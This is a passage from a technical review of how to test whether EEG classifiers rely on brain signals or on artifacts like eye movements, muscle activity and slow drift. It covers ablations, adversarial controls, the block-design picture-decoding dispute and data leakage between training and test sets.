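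Each task had an expected region, where neuroscience places the signal, and a control region that should contribute little. For hand movements, the expected region was a band across the middle of the head, and the control region combined the forehead with the middle of the back of the head. The control electrodes pick up eye movements and the brain's response to whatever is on the screen, so this region is informative about artifacts. The two regions are nearly equal in size on the PhysioNet cap, with 17 electrodes in the expected region and 15 in the control region.

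Širca and colleagues set every channel in a region to zero at test time, without retraining. The table gives the loss in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, from the least to the most affected of the six remaining models.

| Dataset | Expected region zeroed | Control region zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Real movement, High-Gamma | 23.5 to 32.3 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Imagined movement, OpenBMI | 4.4 to 13.4 | 1.0 to 7.3 |
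| Real movement, PhysioNet | 3.0 to 13.5 | 3.9 to 9.2 |
| Imagined movement, PhysioNet | 2.3 to 7.2 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

The High-Gamma result is good evidence that the models used the intended signal, since ablating channels over the middle of the head reduced every model's performance far more than ablating those in the control region, over the forehead and back. In the PhysioNet recordings, the control region mattered more for all six models when people imagined moving and for three of the six when they actually moved. Širca and colleagues attribute this reversal to eye-movement artifacts, which an earlier study had reported in these recordings. The visual response to the marker could also contribute, because the control region includes the back of the head.

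They then left both PhysioNet movement datasets out of their attribution analysis, which is understandable if the aim is to show what models do with clean data. But these datasets gave the clearest evidence that classifiers relied on something other than movement-related brain activity. Attribution maps from them would have helped to estimate how often an artifact-driven classifier produces plausible maps.

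### Plausible maps alongside signs of eye activity

For the other datasets, the maps mostly highlighted the expected areas, which were the middle of the head for movement and the back for responses to a visual target. These maps average only the windows that the model classified correctly and with high confidence. When the task was to tell open eyes from closed ones, Širca and colleagues counted the forehead as an expected region, partly because blinks and eye movements appear there when the eyes are open. A map dominated by eye activity would therefore have counted as plausible, which is reasonable for detecting open eyes but not for studying the brain.

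On the OpenBMI recordings of imagined movement, the maps for NeuroRVQ, LaBraM and EEGNet showed the expected central peak, but also frontal relevance that could come from eye movements. The maps for REVE and CBraMod showed no such frontal relevance. A reader could not have predicted the ablation results from these maps. Zeroing the control region lowered CBraMod's performance by 7.3 points, more than any other model's, and EEGNet's by only 1.7. LaBraM's performance fell about as much when the control region was zeroed (4.5 points) as when the expected region was (4.4), even though its map peaked in the expected region. Some of these drops may be due to the back of the head, and CBraMod generally performs badly when inputs are zeroed.

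Širca and colleagues conclude that a plausible map is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a classifier. Their results support "not sufficient" well, but suppressor variables show that "necessary" is too strong.

Their results are also relevant to the fist experiment, which used LaBraM and recordings from the same PhysioNet collection. When they removed a random 31 of the 64 channels, LaBraM lost only 1.2 points on imagined movement and 0.9 on real movement. Having fewer channels therefore probably does not fully explain the eight-point loss that Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues found after removing ten electrodes. The comparison is rough, because the random channels were scattered, nobody retrained the model, and the task had four classes.

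The two teams also disagree about what the ten suspect electrodes record. Six of them (T7, T8, T9, T10, C5 and C6) are in the region where Širca and colleagues expect the genuine movement signal. If removing those six lowered accuracy, Širca and colleagues would take it as evidence that the model had learned the task, while the other team would take it as evidence of a shortcut.

### Zeroed or missing channels

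Four of the models accept recordings with fewer channels, so Širca and colleagues could leave channels out instead of filling them with zeros. The table compares the average losses over eight datasets, in percentage points. In the random condition, each channel had a 50% chance of being removed.

| Model | Random channels, zeroed | Random channels, left out | Expected region, zeroed | Expected region, left out |
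|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 12.8 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| NeuroRVQ | 11.9 | 4.8 | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| LaBraM | 7.7 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| REVE | 6.8 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 6.8 |

BrainOmni is the most fragile of the four models when random channels are set to zero, but the second most robust when those channels are removed entirely. More than four fifths of its apparent dependence on them was a reaction to the zeros. A working electrode never records a perfectly flat line for four seconds, so training on normal recordings does not teach a model to ignore one. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with blacked-out pixels and shows that transformers, the type of network behind most EEG foundation models, allow parts of the input to be removed more naturally.

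The losses for the expected regions shrink but remain, so the models do depend on those regions. Širca and colleagues report this check only for the expected regions, so the comparison with the control regions still relies on ablation with zeros. Part of each loss in the earlier table may reflect how a model handles zeros.

Another option is to replace a channel with noise of ordinary strength. Širca and colleagues did this for their attribution maps, filtering the noise in the same way as the recordings. In the movement tasks, relevance moved from the replaced electrodes to their neighbours. This is to be expected if neighbouring electrodes record much of the same activity, and it explains how a model can lose a whole region and remain fairly accurate.

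### Removing or keeping the front of the head

Researchers often drop a few frontal electrodes to rule out eye movements. *Global cortical activity predicts shape of hand during grasping* removed FP1, FP2, AF7 and AF8, found that accuracy did not change, and concluded that eye artifacts did not affect the results. The study had other safeguards, including ICA and placing every object in the same spot so that eye movements would be the same each time. The ablation alone is weak evidence, because voltage from the eyes spreads well beyond those four electrodes.

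Keeping only electrodes far from the eyes is a stricter test. *EEG-based Decoding of Selective Visual Attention in Superimposed Videos* (2024) uses EEG to decode which of two overlaid videos a person is attending to. EEG did no better than gaze measurements, which raised the suspicion that the decoder relied on eye movements. The researchers could still decode attention after statistically removing eye-channel signals and gaze speed, and also when they used only channels over the visual cortex. They conclude that brain responses drive the result, but acknowledge that their two measures do not capture everything about eye movements. Eye movements also change the image that reaches the visual cortex, so electrodes at the back of the head can record some gaze information as genuine brain activity.

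In *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction*, Wong, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on each scalp region in five datasets, including tests on new people. Models that used only frontal electrodes ranked above models that used the whole scalp, which looks like confirmation of the textbook pattern for workload.

The whole scalp includes the frontal electrodes, so it cannot contain less information than they do. The frontal models probably did better because they had fewer irrelevant features to choose from. Every model kept only the 24 features that looked best in its training data, and a larger pool offers more chances to pick a feature that looks good by accident. A retrained ablation therefore measures what the training procedure can extract from limited data, which may be less than the data contain.

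Wong and colleagues describe no step for removing eye artifacts except a filter that kept 0.5 to 45 Hz, and most blink energy falls inside that range. In the dataset based on the MATB, four of the eight electrodes were on the forehead. Wong and colleagues mention eye and face activity to explain why the forehead was less useful in one dataset, but attribute its usefulness elsewhere to brain activity. If blinks varied with workload, they would also have made the frontal models accurate.

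### Frequency bands

To ablate a frequency band, a researcher can filter it out. A classifier that detects workload through theta should become less accurate without 4 to 8 Hz, while one that relies on muscle tension should lose more accuracy without the frequencies above 20 Hz. Filtering leaves a gap in the spectrum that no natural recording has, so it raises the same problem as zeroed channels. The researcher can retrain the classifier on the filtered recordings, or replace the band with the same band from another randomly chosen window, which keeps its usual strength but breaks its connection with the label.

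Filtering changes the input. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) instead removes information about a feature from inside the model. It examines 63 standard EEG features, including band power, in three foundation models and five clinical tasks, which gives 945 combinations. For each one, the researchers find the layer whose activity best predicts the feature. They then identify the directions in which that activity varies with the feature and remove them:

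h′ = h − (h − μ)Π

Here h is the layer's activity for one window, μ is its average, and Π is the projection onto those directions. The rest of the model runs as usual on h′. They count the feature as used if performance on new people falls reliably, and by more than it does when they remove the same number of random directions.

By this criterion, the models used the feature in 648 combinations. In another 199, the feature was present in the model's activity, but removing it did not reliably reduce performance. This distinction is useful because a model can represent theta power without basing its answer on it. The models used frequency-based features most consistently.

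The figure of 648 may be too high. A random direction typically carries much less of a layer's activity than one that follows a major feature of the EEG, so random directions are a weak baseline. Many of the 63 features also rise and fall together, so removing one removes part of the others. Similarly, if an artifact such as blinking raises theta power, the directions that vary with theta also vary with blinks, and the procedure removes both.

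### Cleaning as an ablation

Artifact cleaning can serve as an ablation that targets a source of signal, such as eye or muscle activity, instead of a channel or a frequency band. Researchers remove that activity from the training and test data, retrain the classifier and compare accuracies. Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2025) varied the preprocessing in seven experiments with 40 participants and trained two kinds of classifier (*How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*). Every artifact-correction step reduced accuracy. Filtering out more of the lowest frequencies consistently increased accuracy, which suggests that those frequencies held more noise than useful information.

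As with the on-road driving data of Alosaimi and colleagues, the classifiers may have been using artifacts, or cleaning may have removed useful brain activity. O'Reilly and Huberty (2026) note in *Isolating Eye-Movement Artifacts from EEG Signals* that it is difficult to tell whether subtracting the eye components found by ICA also removes brain activity.

Cleaning can also leave some of the artifact behind. Removing 95% of a blink at the forehead still leaves 5 to 10 microvolts, about the size of ordinary brain signals, and a retrained classifier can give that remainder more weight. *Decoding attention control and selection in visual spatial attention* cites evidence that ICA may leave enough eye-movement signal for a classifier to use, and checks for this by repeating the analysis on two cleaned channels near the eyes.

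| Accuracy after cleaning and retraining | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Falls | The artifact helped, or cleaning removed useful brain activity |
| Stays the same | The artifact did not help, cleaning left enough of it, or other signals made up for its loss |
| Rises | The artifact was mainly noise |

To choose between these explanations, a researcher needs to know what the cleaning removed. O'Reilly and Huberty offer a way to measure this. They train a network on eye-tracking data to predict the part of the EEG that eye movements can explain. They also use a realistic head model to simulate the voltage that the moving eyes produce. Comparing the two separates the eyes' own voltage, which cleaning should remove, from brain activity that accompanies eye movements, which it should leave. A fall in accuracy after cleaning would be much easier to interpret if researchers knew how much eye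 voltage the method leaves in and how much brain activity it takes out.

### When signal and artifact share a channel and a band

None of these methods can distinguish blinks from brain activity in the earlier example of a classifier that used only theta power at Fz. Its inputs were the same whichever of the two raised theta during the hard task. Removing Fz, removing the theta band or replacing theta with its average reduces accuracy to 50% in both cases. Retraining on alpha, which did not differ between the tasks, also gives 50% in both.

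An ablation operates on the recorded values, so if two datasets contain the same values with the same labels, every ablation gives the same result on both, with or without retraining, however different the sources were. Using more models or dividing the scalp more finely does not change this.

Blinks and frontal theta differ somewhat in location and frequency, so an ablation can separate them to the extent that the classifier uses those differences. To separate signals that look the same in both respects, the researcher needs another measurement, such as eye tracking, or an experiment in which blinking and workload do not change together.

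## Which controls separate an artifact from the intended signal?

An adversarial control tests a classifier on recordings that contain either an artifact or the intended signal, but not both. Before running it, the researcher predicts how a classifier that relies on the signal and one that relies on the artifact would each classify these recordings. The test is useful only if the two predictions differ.

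### Steering left while looking right

Suppose a classifier sorts EEG windows into left and right turns and is correct 84% of the time in ordinary driving, where people look into the turn. The researcher then records trials in which drivers steer left while reading a sign on the right, or the reverse, and tests the classifier on them without retraining it. A classifier that detects the intention to steer should stay near 84%. One that detects only gaze still identifies the direction of gaze 84% of the time, but drivers are now looking away from the turn, so its accuracy falls to 16%.

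Many classifiers would use both. Let S be the steering direction and G the gaze direction, each +1 for right and −1 for left, and let the classifier compute

f = aS + bG + noise

where the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a positive f means "right". If Φ(z) is the probability that such noise is below z, the accuracy is Φ(a + b) when gaze and steering agree and Φ(a − b) when they are opposed. All the invented classifiers in the table have a + b = 1, so ordinary driving cannot distinguish them.

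| Weight on intention (a) | Weight on gaze (b) | Gaze and steering agree | Gaze straight ahead | Gaze and steering opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 84% | 77% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 84% | 60% | 31% |
| 0 | 1 | 84% | 50% | 16% |

The accuracy in the third row is 50% because the classifier has learned two things that cancel each other out on these trials, not because it has learned nothing. Asking drivers to look straight ahead also separates the rows, but the gap between the extremes is half as wide. With 100 opposed trials, chance would move an accuracy of 84% or 16% by about seven points either way, so a small experiment is enough to tell the extremes apart.

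Opposed trials are also harder for the driver, which might weaken the brain signal. A weaker signal could explain a fall in accuracy from 84% to 75%, but not a fall to well below 50%, because a classifier that loses the signal can only guess. The test also separates intention only from gaze. The road still swings across the screen in every turn, so a classifier that detects the brain's response to that movement would pass. The television study of imagined steering had no opposed trials, so its high accuracy is compatible with every row of the table.

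In *Eye Movements during Auditory Attention Predict Individual Differences in Dorsal Attention Network*, people told to listen to their left or right ear shifted their gaze towards that side, although the screen showed no cue. A classifier that seems to detect which voice a person is attending to could be detecting this shift instead. Researchers at KU Leuven have published recordings that control for gaze, the *Audiovisual, Gaze-controlled Auditory Attention Decoding Dataset KU Leuven (AV-GC-AAD)*. They warn users that various published algorithms do not perform significantly above chance on them. This would be expected if the algorithms had relied on gaze, but a weak brain signal would have the same result.

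### Classifiers that receive only the artifact

An easier control is to train a classifier on only the suspected artifact, such as gaze position from an eye tracker. If this classifier succeeds, the artifact is sufficient to predict the label. This does not show that the EEG classifier uses the artifact, since the brain signal might also be sufficient.

Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, used this control on their own experiment and found that it undermined their main result. They recorded magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, while participants saw a striped pattern at one of three angles for a fifth of a second, then kept it in mind for eight seconds. Throughout the delay, a classifier trained on the MEG gave the correct angle an average probability of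 about 37%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The signal seemed to come partly from the back of the head, where the visual cortex is. The researchers had already used independent component analysis (ICA) to remove eye-movement signals from the data.

A second classifier received only the horizontal and vertical gaze position. Its output also followed the remembered angle, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). Participants moved their eyes along the direction of the stripes, by 0.23 degrees of visual angle on average. When they had to rotate the pattern mentally, their gaze moved with the imagined pattern for roughly the first 60 degrees of rotation.

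Mostert and colleagues point out that eye movements could also explain the location at the back of the head, because they change the image that reaches the visual cortex. The same objection applies to *Predictable motion is progressively extrapolated across temporally distinct processing stages* (2025), which cites the importance of electrodes over the visual cortex as evidence against eye movements, which the researchers did not track. Its argument from timing is better, because the main models learned only from activity 75 to 125 milliseconds after a flash, and the effects of eye movements typically begin after 200 milliseconds.

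To avoid this problem, Mostert and colleagues trained a new decoder on separate blocks in which striped patterns flashed up while participants watched a central dot for a flicker. Gaze did not predict the angle in these blocks, so the decoder could not have learned to rely on gaze. When they applied this decoder to the memory task, it tracked the pattern's angle for a little over a second instead of the full eight. Eye movements probably explain much of the difference. The decoder might also have missed some genuine memory signal, because remembering a pattern need not produce the same brain activity as seeing one.

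A classifier trained only on the artifact can also provide useful evidence when it fails. In *Decoding the Temporal Dynamics of Covert Spatial Attention Using Multivariate EEG Analysis*, eye position could not be used to distinguish attention to the left from attention to the right, so it could not fully explain why EEG could. In *A matter of availability*, EEG had stopped predicting the width of remembered stripes by 1,180 milliseconds, and gaze began to predict it only after 1,400 milliseconds.

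These results apply only to the task and measurement used. Thielen, van Lier and van Gerven (2018), in *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions*, could not predict the angle of a striped pattern from eye movements when people viewed it passively. But *Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation and active viewing* reports that eye movements can be a confound when people have a task involving what they see. A failed gaze classifier also provides no evidence about muscle activity.

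### Decoding when nobody is doing the task

Participants cannot form the intention that the classifier should detect until a cue tells them what to do. If a classifier predicts the label from data recorded before the cue, it must be using something else. This holds only if the order of trials is unpredictable, because participants who know what is coming can prepare for it. Data recorded after the task can be used for a similar check.

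In *Unpacking the Success of Riemannian Tangent Space Decoding for Speech Imagery*, Tates, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues (2026) ran the second kind of check on a popular method for recognising imagined words. The method measures how strongly each pair of channels varies together in several frequency bands and gives the results to a linear classifier. The researchers applied it to two influential datasets with 15 participants each, distinguishing two words or sounds at a time. The table gives median accuracies. For the first column, they kept related windows together in either the training data or the test data.

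| Dataset | During imagery | Half-second after imagery | During imagery, windows split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 BCI Competition | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| Nguyen | 74% | 55% | 89% |

In the competition data, the classifier did almost as well when participants had stopped imagining words. Tates and colleagues conclude that it was using slow changes over the recording session, which would predict the word if trials with the same word were close together. The organisers shuffled the trials before publishing them, so nobody can reconstruct the original order and remove the problem. The result is not the definitive proof the researchers call it, because brain activity from the imagined word could last into the next half-second.

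The Nguyen data passed the check, since accuracy fell nearly to chance once the task ended. Tates and colleagues at first take this to confirm that the classifier detects imagined speech, but their other results point to a different explanation. Accuracy was clearly above chance only when the classifier compared the long word "cooperate" with the short word "in", where median accuracy was about 75%. For pairs of similar length, such as "in" and "out", accuracy was close to chance.

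Imagining a longer word takes longer, which gives facial tension more time to build up. The written word also stayed on the screen throughout, so the two conditions looked different. In the participant with the highest accuracy, the classifier gave most weight to electrodes at the right front and side of the head, and signals there had more high-frequency power for "cooperate", as muscle tension would produce. In another participant, the important electrodes were at the back of the head and the difference was at low frequencies, which fits a response to the word on the screen. Suppressor variables can also get high weights, but they would not differ between the two words as these signals did.

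Both of these alternative signals disappear when the task ends, so a check outside the task can expose slow drift but not an artifact that the task itself produces.

The input window can also include the brain's response to a cue. In *Visual cues can bias EEG Deep Learning models*, Trocellier, N'Kaoua and Lotte (2024) trained a neural network to classify imagined movements. Accuracy was 86.82% when the input covered the four seconds from the appearance of the cue, and 76.11% when it started half a second later. Attribution maps showed that the first network used brain responses to the cue and that the second used different features.

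Attribution maps succeeded here by comparing two networks whose inputs differed in a known way. The loss of 10.7 points does not exactly measure the cue's effect, because the later window also misses any imagined movement in the first half-second. The later window may also contain artifacts, because if the cue draws the eyes to one side, they may still be there half a second later.

### The dispute over pictures shown in blocks

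In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and others published a dataset in which six people viewed 2,000 photographs from 40 categories, such as pandas and pizzas, for half a second each. A neural network classified the EEG recordings by category with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But all 50 photographs in a category were shown consecutively, in a single block, and the training and test sets both included EEG segments from every block. Because EEG drifts over minutes, segments recorded close together resemble each other whatever the person is looking at, so the network could have identified the block instead of the category.

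Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* by recording EEG from six new people as they viewed the same photographs, once in blocks and once in random order. All their classifiers performed at chance on the random-order recordings. They then relabeled those recordings, giving each run of 50 mixed pictures a single arbitrary label, so the label depended on when a picture appeared and not on what it showed. Classifiers predicted these labels almost perfectly from unfiltered recordings.

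The original recordings also suggested an artifact. A single one-millisecond sample, taken at random while a picture was on the screen, was enough for high accuracy, although the brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds. Removing slow activity from the recordings cut the original network's accuracy from about 93% (the published code scored higher than the paper reported) to about 30%.

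Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They agreed that slow drift had inflated the result but reported that a newer network still reached about 50% accuracy after filtering. They also ran their own control, using the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. If drift were driving the network, it should have assigned these blank periods to the block before or after. Four networks did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, where chance was 5%.

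When Palazzo and colleagues repeated the false-label test on new recordings, accuracy was between 5.1% and 11.4%, again not far above the 2.5% chance level. They argued that participants in the critical study had stopped paying attention during sessions of over 23 minutes without reported breaks, so the recordings contained little except drift.

The blank-screen control does not rule out that the networks recognised blocks. They were trained only on windows with pictures, and a blank screen changes the EEG itself, so a network that recognised blocks during pictures might fail to do so during blank screens. The new recordings also included the true categories in random order, and every network performed at chance on these, as the critics would predict. Palazzo and colleagues attribute this result to the random order, which they say suppresses the brain's response to the pictures.

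They also defended their results as plausible. The network did best with frequencies between 55 and 95 Hz, and they wrote that this agreed with research on attention and visual processing. Muscle activity is also most likely to dominate scalp recordings at these frequencies.

Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021) later tested the explanation about attention in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*. They showed one man 40,000 pictures in random order, with a one-second gap after each picture and breaks between runs. His EEG showed a clear response when pictures appeared in all 100 runs, so he was watching. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy, while the network from the reply reached only 2.5%. The researchers conclude that "the EEG signal encodes a clock", and that a classifier can use this timing information in any design where category is correlated with time.

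Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs*, then averaged trials from the same category to reduce noise. With 20 trials per average, the best classifier reached 17.5% accuracy, and the disputed network was still at chance. Averaging also produced results above chance on the random-order recordings from the critical study, so participants in that study cannot have ignored the pictures altogether.

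To record signals without brain activity, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put 64-electrode EEG caps on ten watermelons for over an hour each in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*. They labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had taken part in three well-known experiments. They also applied these labels to EEG from ten people who had been listening to speech, which had nothing to do with the labels. The table gives the accuracy of a simple neural network, first when the training and test data include windows from the same blocks, then when whole blocks are held out for testing.

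| Labels copied from | Chance | Watermelons, shared blocks | Watermelons, held-out blocks | People, shared blocks | People, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture categories | 2.5% | 88.8% | Not possible | 69.8% | Not possible |
| Emotions | 25% | 88.7% | 24.7% | 74.4% | 25.3% |
| Direction of attention | 50% | 82.7% | 50.0% | 93.3% | 59.3% |

Holding out blocks is impossible in the first row because each category has only one block. Xu and colleagues also found high accuracy in every frequency band, which weakens the argument that filtering solves the problem.

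The watermelon recordings work like an artifact-only classifier. They show that drift is enough to explain the 82.9% accuracy, but not what a network trained on recordings from people used. The random-order recordings separate the two explanations because drift no longer predicts the category, while the pictures still do. The disputed network failed on these recordings even with 40,000 trials, which favours the critics' explanation.

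The pilots' study of cockpit automation had the same flaw. But random order would not remove every shortcut. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) concerns a separate problem that arises when the same stimuli appear in both the training and test data.

### Shuffled labels

Researchers often shuffle the labels, repeat the whole analysis and check that accuracy falls to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure is leaking information, for instance because the researchers used the test data to choose the features. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high accuracy can get by luck alone.

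A fall to chance after shuffling doesn't show that a classifier uses the intended signal. A classifier that relied only on gaze would also fall to chance, because shuffling breaks the label's connection with every artifact too.

How the labels are shuffled also matters. Shuffling the labels of the 2017 pictures one window at a time would give neighbouring windows different labels, so the network could no longer gain accuracy by recognising the block. Accuracy would fall to chance even though the original result came from drift. Shuffling whole blocks would only rename the categories, so accuracy would stay at 82.9% whether the classifier was genuine or driven by drift. Neither shuffle distinguishes the two cases, but the false-label test did because the recordings mixed the categories within each block.

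### Matching and regression

If researchers have measured the artifact, they can select trials in which it no longer predicts the label. Suppose drivers look into the turn in 900 of 1,000 turns and away from it in the other 100. The researchers keep the 100 opposed trials and draw 100 of the others, balanced between left and right. On this matched set, the pure gaze classifier from the steering example scores 84% on the trials where gaze and turn agree and 16% on the opposed trials, which averages to 50%, while the intention classifier stays at 84%. Matching discards four fifths of the data in this example. Comparing imagined words of similar length is also a form of matching, but it changes the task, since a long and a short word might differ more in the brain for legitimate reasons.

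Regression keeps all the trials and subtracts the part of each channel that the measured artifact can predict. It can remove too much. Let a frontal channel record

x = S + 2G

where S is now the brain's signal for steering and 2G the voltage from the eyes. If gaze matches steering in 90% of trials, the correlation between S and G is 0.8. Regressing x on G then gives a slope of 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, because the calculation credits gaze with everything that usually accompanies it. Subtracting 2.8G leaves S − 0.8G. In the trials where gaze and steering agree, this equals 0.2S, so four fifths of the brain signal has gone. If they always agreed, nothing would remain.

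A researcher can avoid this by estimating the slope from a separate recording in which the driver looks left and right without steering. The slope is then 2, and the subtraction leaves exactly S. The memory experiment used a similar approach, training the decoder on separate blocks in which gaze and the label were unrelated.

Cleaning can also remove too little. Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-D3*, filtered out everything below 8 Hz and above 40 Hz, which left no visible blinks in the recordings. They then trained a small network with two layers of filters to restore the original signal at a forehead electrode. It recovered most of the blinks, even in people whose recordings were not in its training data, so a classifier could also detect blinks in filtered recordings.

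### Adding a recorded glance

An artifact-only classifier shows that gaze could predict the label. To test whether a particular EEG classifier responds to gaze, a researcher can record the voltage from a glance to the right, add it to clean recordings of left turns, and see whether the predictions change. The addition is realistic because voltages from the eyes and the brain add up at each electrode.

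In the steering example, adding a glance away from the turn to a trial with gaze straight ahead would not require the drivers to do anything unusual. Accuracy would change from the fourth column of the table to the fifth, staying at 84% for the intention classifier but falling from 69% to 50% for an even mixture and from 50% to 16% for the pure gaze classifier.

The researcher has to add the glance to every channel in its natural proportions. A classifier might use an eye channel only to cancel gaze from the other channels, and adding a glance to one channel alone would disrupt that cancellation. The glance should also be of typical size, since a huge artifact could disrupt any classifier. An upward glance of the same size is a useful comparison because it does not favour left or right. If it changes the answers as often as a sideways glance does, the classifier is reacting to unusual input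 and not to the direction of gaze.

Even a careful injection of eye-movement voltage leaves out the brain activity that accompanies a real glance, such as the response to the shifted image. A classifier unaffected by the added voltage could still depend on that response.

Palazzo and colleagues used a cruder injection in the picture dispute. They deliberately filtered their recordings across channels instead of across time, which imprinted a regular pattern that imitated drift, and then trained new networks. One network, trained separately on each person, reached 66.8% on the blocked pictures and 47.2% on false labels, broadly like the critics' results. This confirms that strong drift can produce such results, but it doesn't show that the critics' recordings contained more drift than the original ones.

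### Training a classifier to ignore the artifact

Instead of testing for reliance on gaze, researchers can try to prevent it. One approach trains a second network to predict gaze from the classifier's internal activity, and penalises the classifier whenever the second network succeeds. The classifier then learns to minimise

steering error − λ × gaze-prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training works perfectly, the internal activity contains no information about gaze.

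Requiring a classifier's answers to be unrelated to gaze can be too strict. Suppose again that gaze matches steering in 90% of trials. The classifier's answers will then agree with gaze in half of all trials, and at best all of those answers are correct. In the other half, its answers are correct only when steering is opposite to gaze, which happens in just 10% of all trials. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 50% + 10% = 60%, even if the brain signal reveals the intention perfectly. A better penalty would apply separately to left turns and to right turns, so that the classifier's answers could be related to gaze only through the steering direction. The classifier can learn to separate steering from gaze only if the training data include enough trials in which the two are opposed.

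Ludwig and colleagues instead use EEG-D3, a method that separates the recording into components before anyone trains a classifier. A network receives 1.5 seconds of EEG and predicts which part of the trial it came from. Its 16 small sub-networks cannot exchange information, and each produces one number, the component. They trained the network on four datasets of real and imagined movement, whose trials have different timing. Blinks and movement signals that coincide in one dataset may not coincide in another, which encourages the network to separate them.

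The researchers then identified components by their location, their frequency and their response to different events. One was strongest at electrodes near the right eye and responded to isolated blinks. Another followed the appearance of the cue. They kept only two components, which tracked the weakening of a brain rhythm during movement and its rebound afterwards. They then trained a six-parameter linear classifier to distinguish movement from rest.

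They tested it with an adversarial control. During training, "rest" meant the period before the cue. For the test, they replaced that period with trials in which the usual cue appeared but the participant stayed still. A classifier that had learned to detect the cue, or the way people hold back their blinks during a trial, should mistake these trials for movement. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for people not in the training data.

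| Classifier | Start of movement | After movement |
|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | −18 | −16 |
| EEGConformer | −16 | −17 |
| EEG-D3 with two components | +3 | −2 |

EEGNet and EEGConformer, two standard networks, had been more accurate than EEG-D3 on the ordinary test. Testing on new people had not revealed the problem, because new people also respond to the cue and hold back their blinks.

The result for EEG-D3 is somewhat less impressive than the table suggests. Ludwig and colleagues chose the two components partly because they showed little activity on the trials without movement, so the selection itself partly accounts for the good performance on those trials. It does not affect the standard networks' drop in performance.

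EEG-D3 also cannot yet help with steering. It separates signals only if they occur at different times within a trial in at least one dataset, and it puts left-hand and right-hand movements into the same components. Ludwig and colleagues suggest including both movements in one trial to separate them. For steering, glances and turns would also need to occur at different times within a trial, because the method could not otherwise separate them.

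## What do tests on new people, sessions and sites rule out?

A test on new people exposes shortcuts that are specific to one person or one recording. Such shortcuts can raise a classifier's accuracy to nearly 100% even when it does no better than guessing on anyone new. The test can't expose a shortcut that everyone shares. For example, EEGNet and EEGConformer classified movement well in people outside their training data, even though both relied partly on a shortcut of this kind.

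### How leakage arises

Neural networks need many training examples, but EEG studies often have fewer than a hundred participants. Researchers therefore cut each recording into short windows and treat every window as an example. Many then shuffle all the windows and set some aside for testing.

The windows often overlap. Suppose each window shares half its samples with the window before it and the other half with the window after it, and a random 80% of windows go into the training data. Then 64% of test windows have both neighbours in the training data, so the network was trained on every voltage in them. Another 32% have one neighbour there, and 4% have neither.

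Windows that don't overlap can still leak, as in the pilots' study, because windows from one recording share the same electrode contact and the same person's resting rhythms. This matters most for diagnoses, as Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, because every window from a patient has the same label, so a network only has to recognise the patient. When the label changes within a recording, as with seizures, the network has to learn something about the label, though it may be something specific to that patient or that seizure.

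### How much leakage inflates accuracy

Brookshire and colleagues measured both cases with network designs from earlier papers. One network separated 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. The other detected seizures in 14 people with epilepsy. In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) ran a similar comparison for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 121 children and Parkinson's disease in 149 adults. Aggul used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

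*Advancing Cognitive Load Detection in Simulated Driving Scenarios* (Khan, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect for workload. In the study, 38 people drove through simulated rain at night while doing an n-back task with spoken digits. The researchers recorded functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain, and trained EEGNet to identify the level of the task. They shuffled windows of the recordings to "remove any sequence bias" before dividing them into training and test sets, which spread each person's windows across both. The network was 100% accurate with overlapping windows and 97% without overlap.

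The same group reanalysed the recordings in a follow-up, *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (Khan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), keeping each participant's data entirely in either the training or the test set. The highest accuracy on unseen participants across several dozen settings was 56.1%, so the accuracy to expect from any one setting is probably a little lower.

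The last column of the table gives the share of the advantage over guessing that remained in tests on new people. The figures for driving are from non-overlapping windows.

| Task | Guessing | Same people in training and test | New people | Share of advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 50% | 99.8% | 53.0% | 6% |
| Seizures | 50% | 79.1% | 65.1% | 52% |
| ADHD | 50% | 95.6% | 61.0% | 24% |
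| Parkinson's disease | 50% | 92.0% | 56.2% | 15% |
| Workload while driving | 33.3% | 97.3% | 56.1% | 36% |

The seizure detector kept the largest share, as expected for a label that changes within each recording. Leakage also distorted the choice of settings in the driving study. The network did best with overlapping windows and the smallest training steps when windows were shuffled, but with no overlap and the largest steps when it was tested on unseen participants. A researcher who tunes a network on a leaking split may choose settings that help it memorize people.

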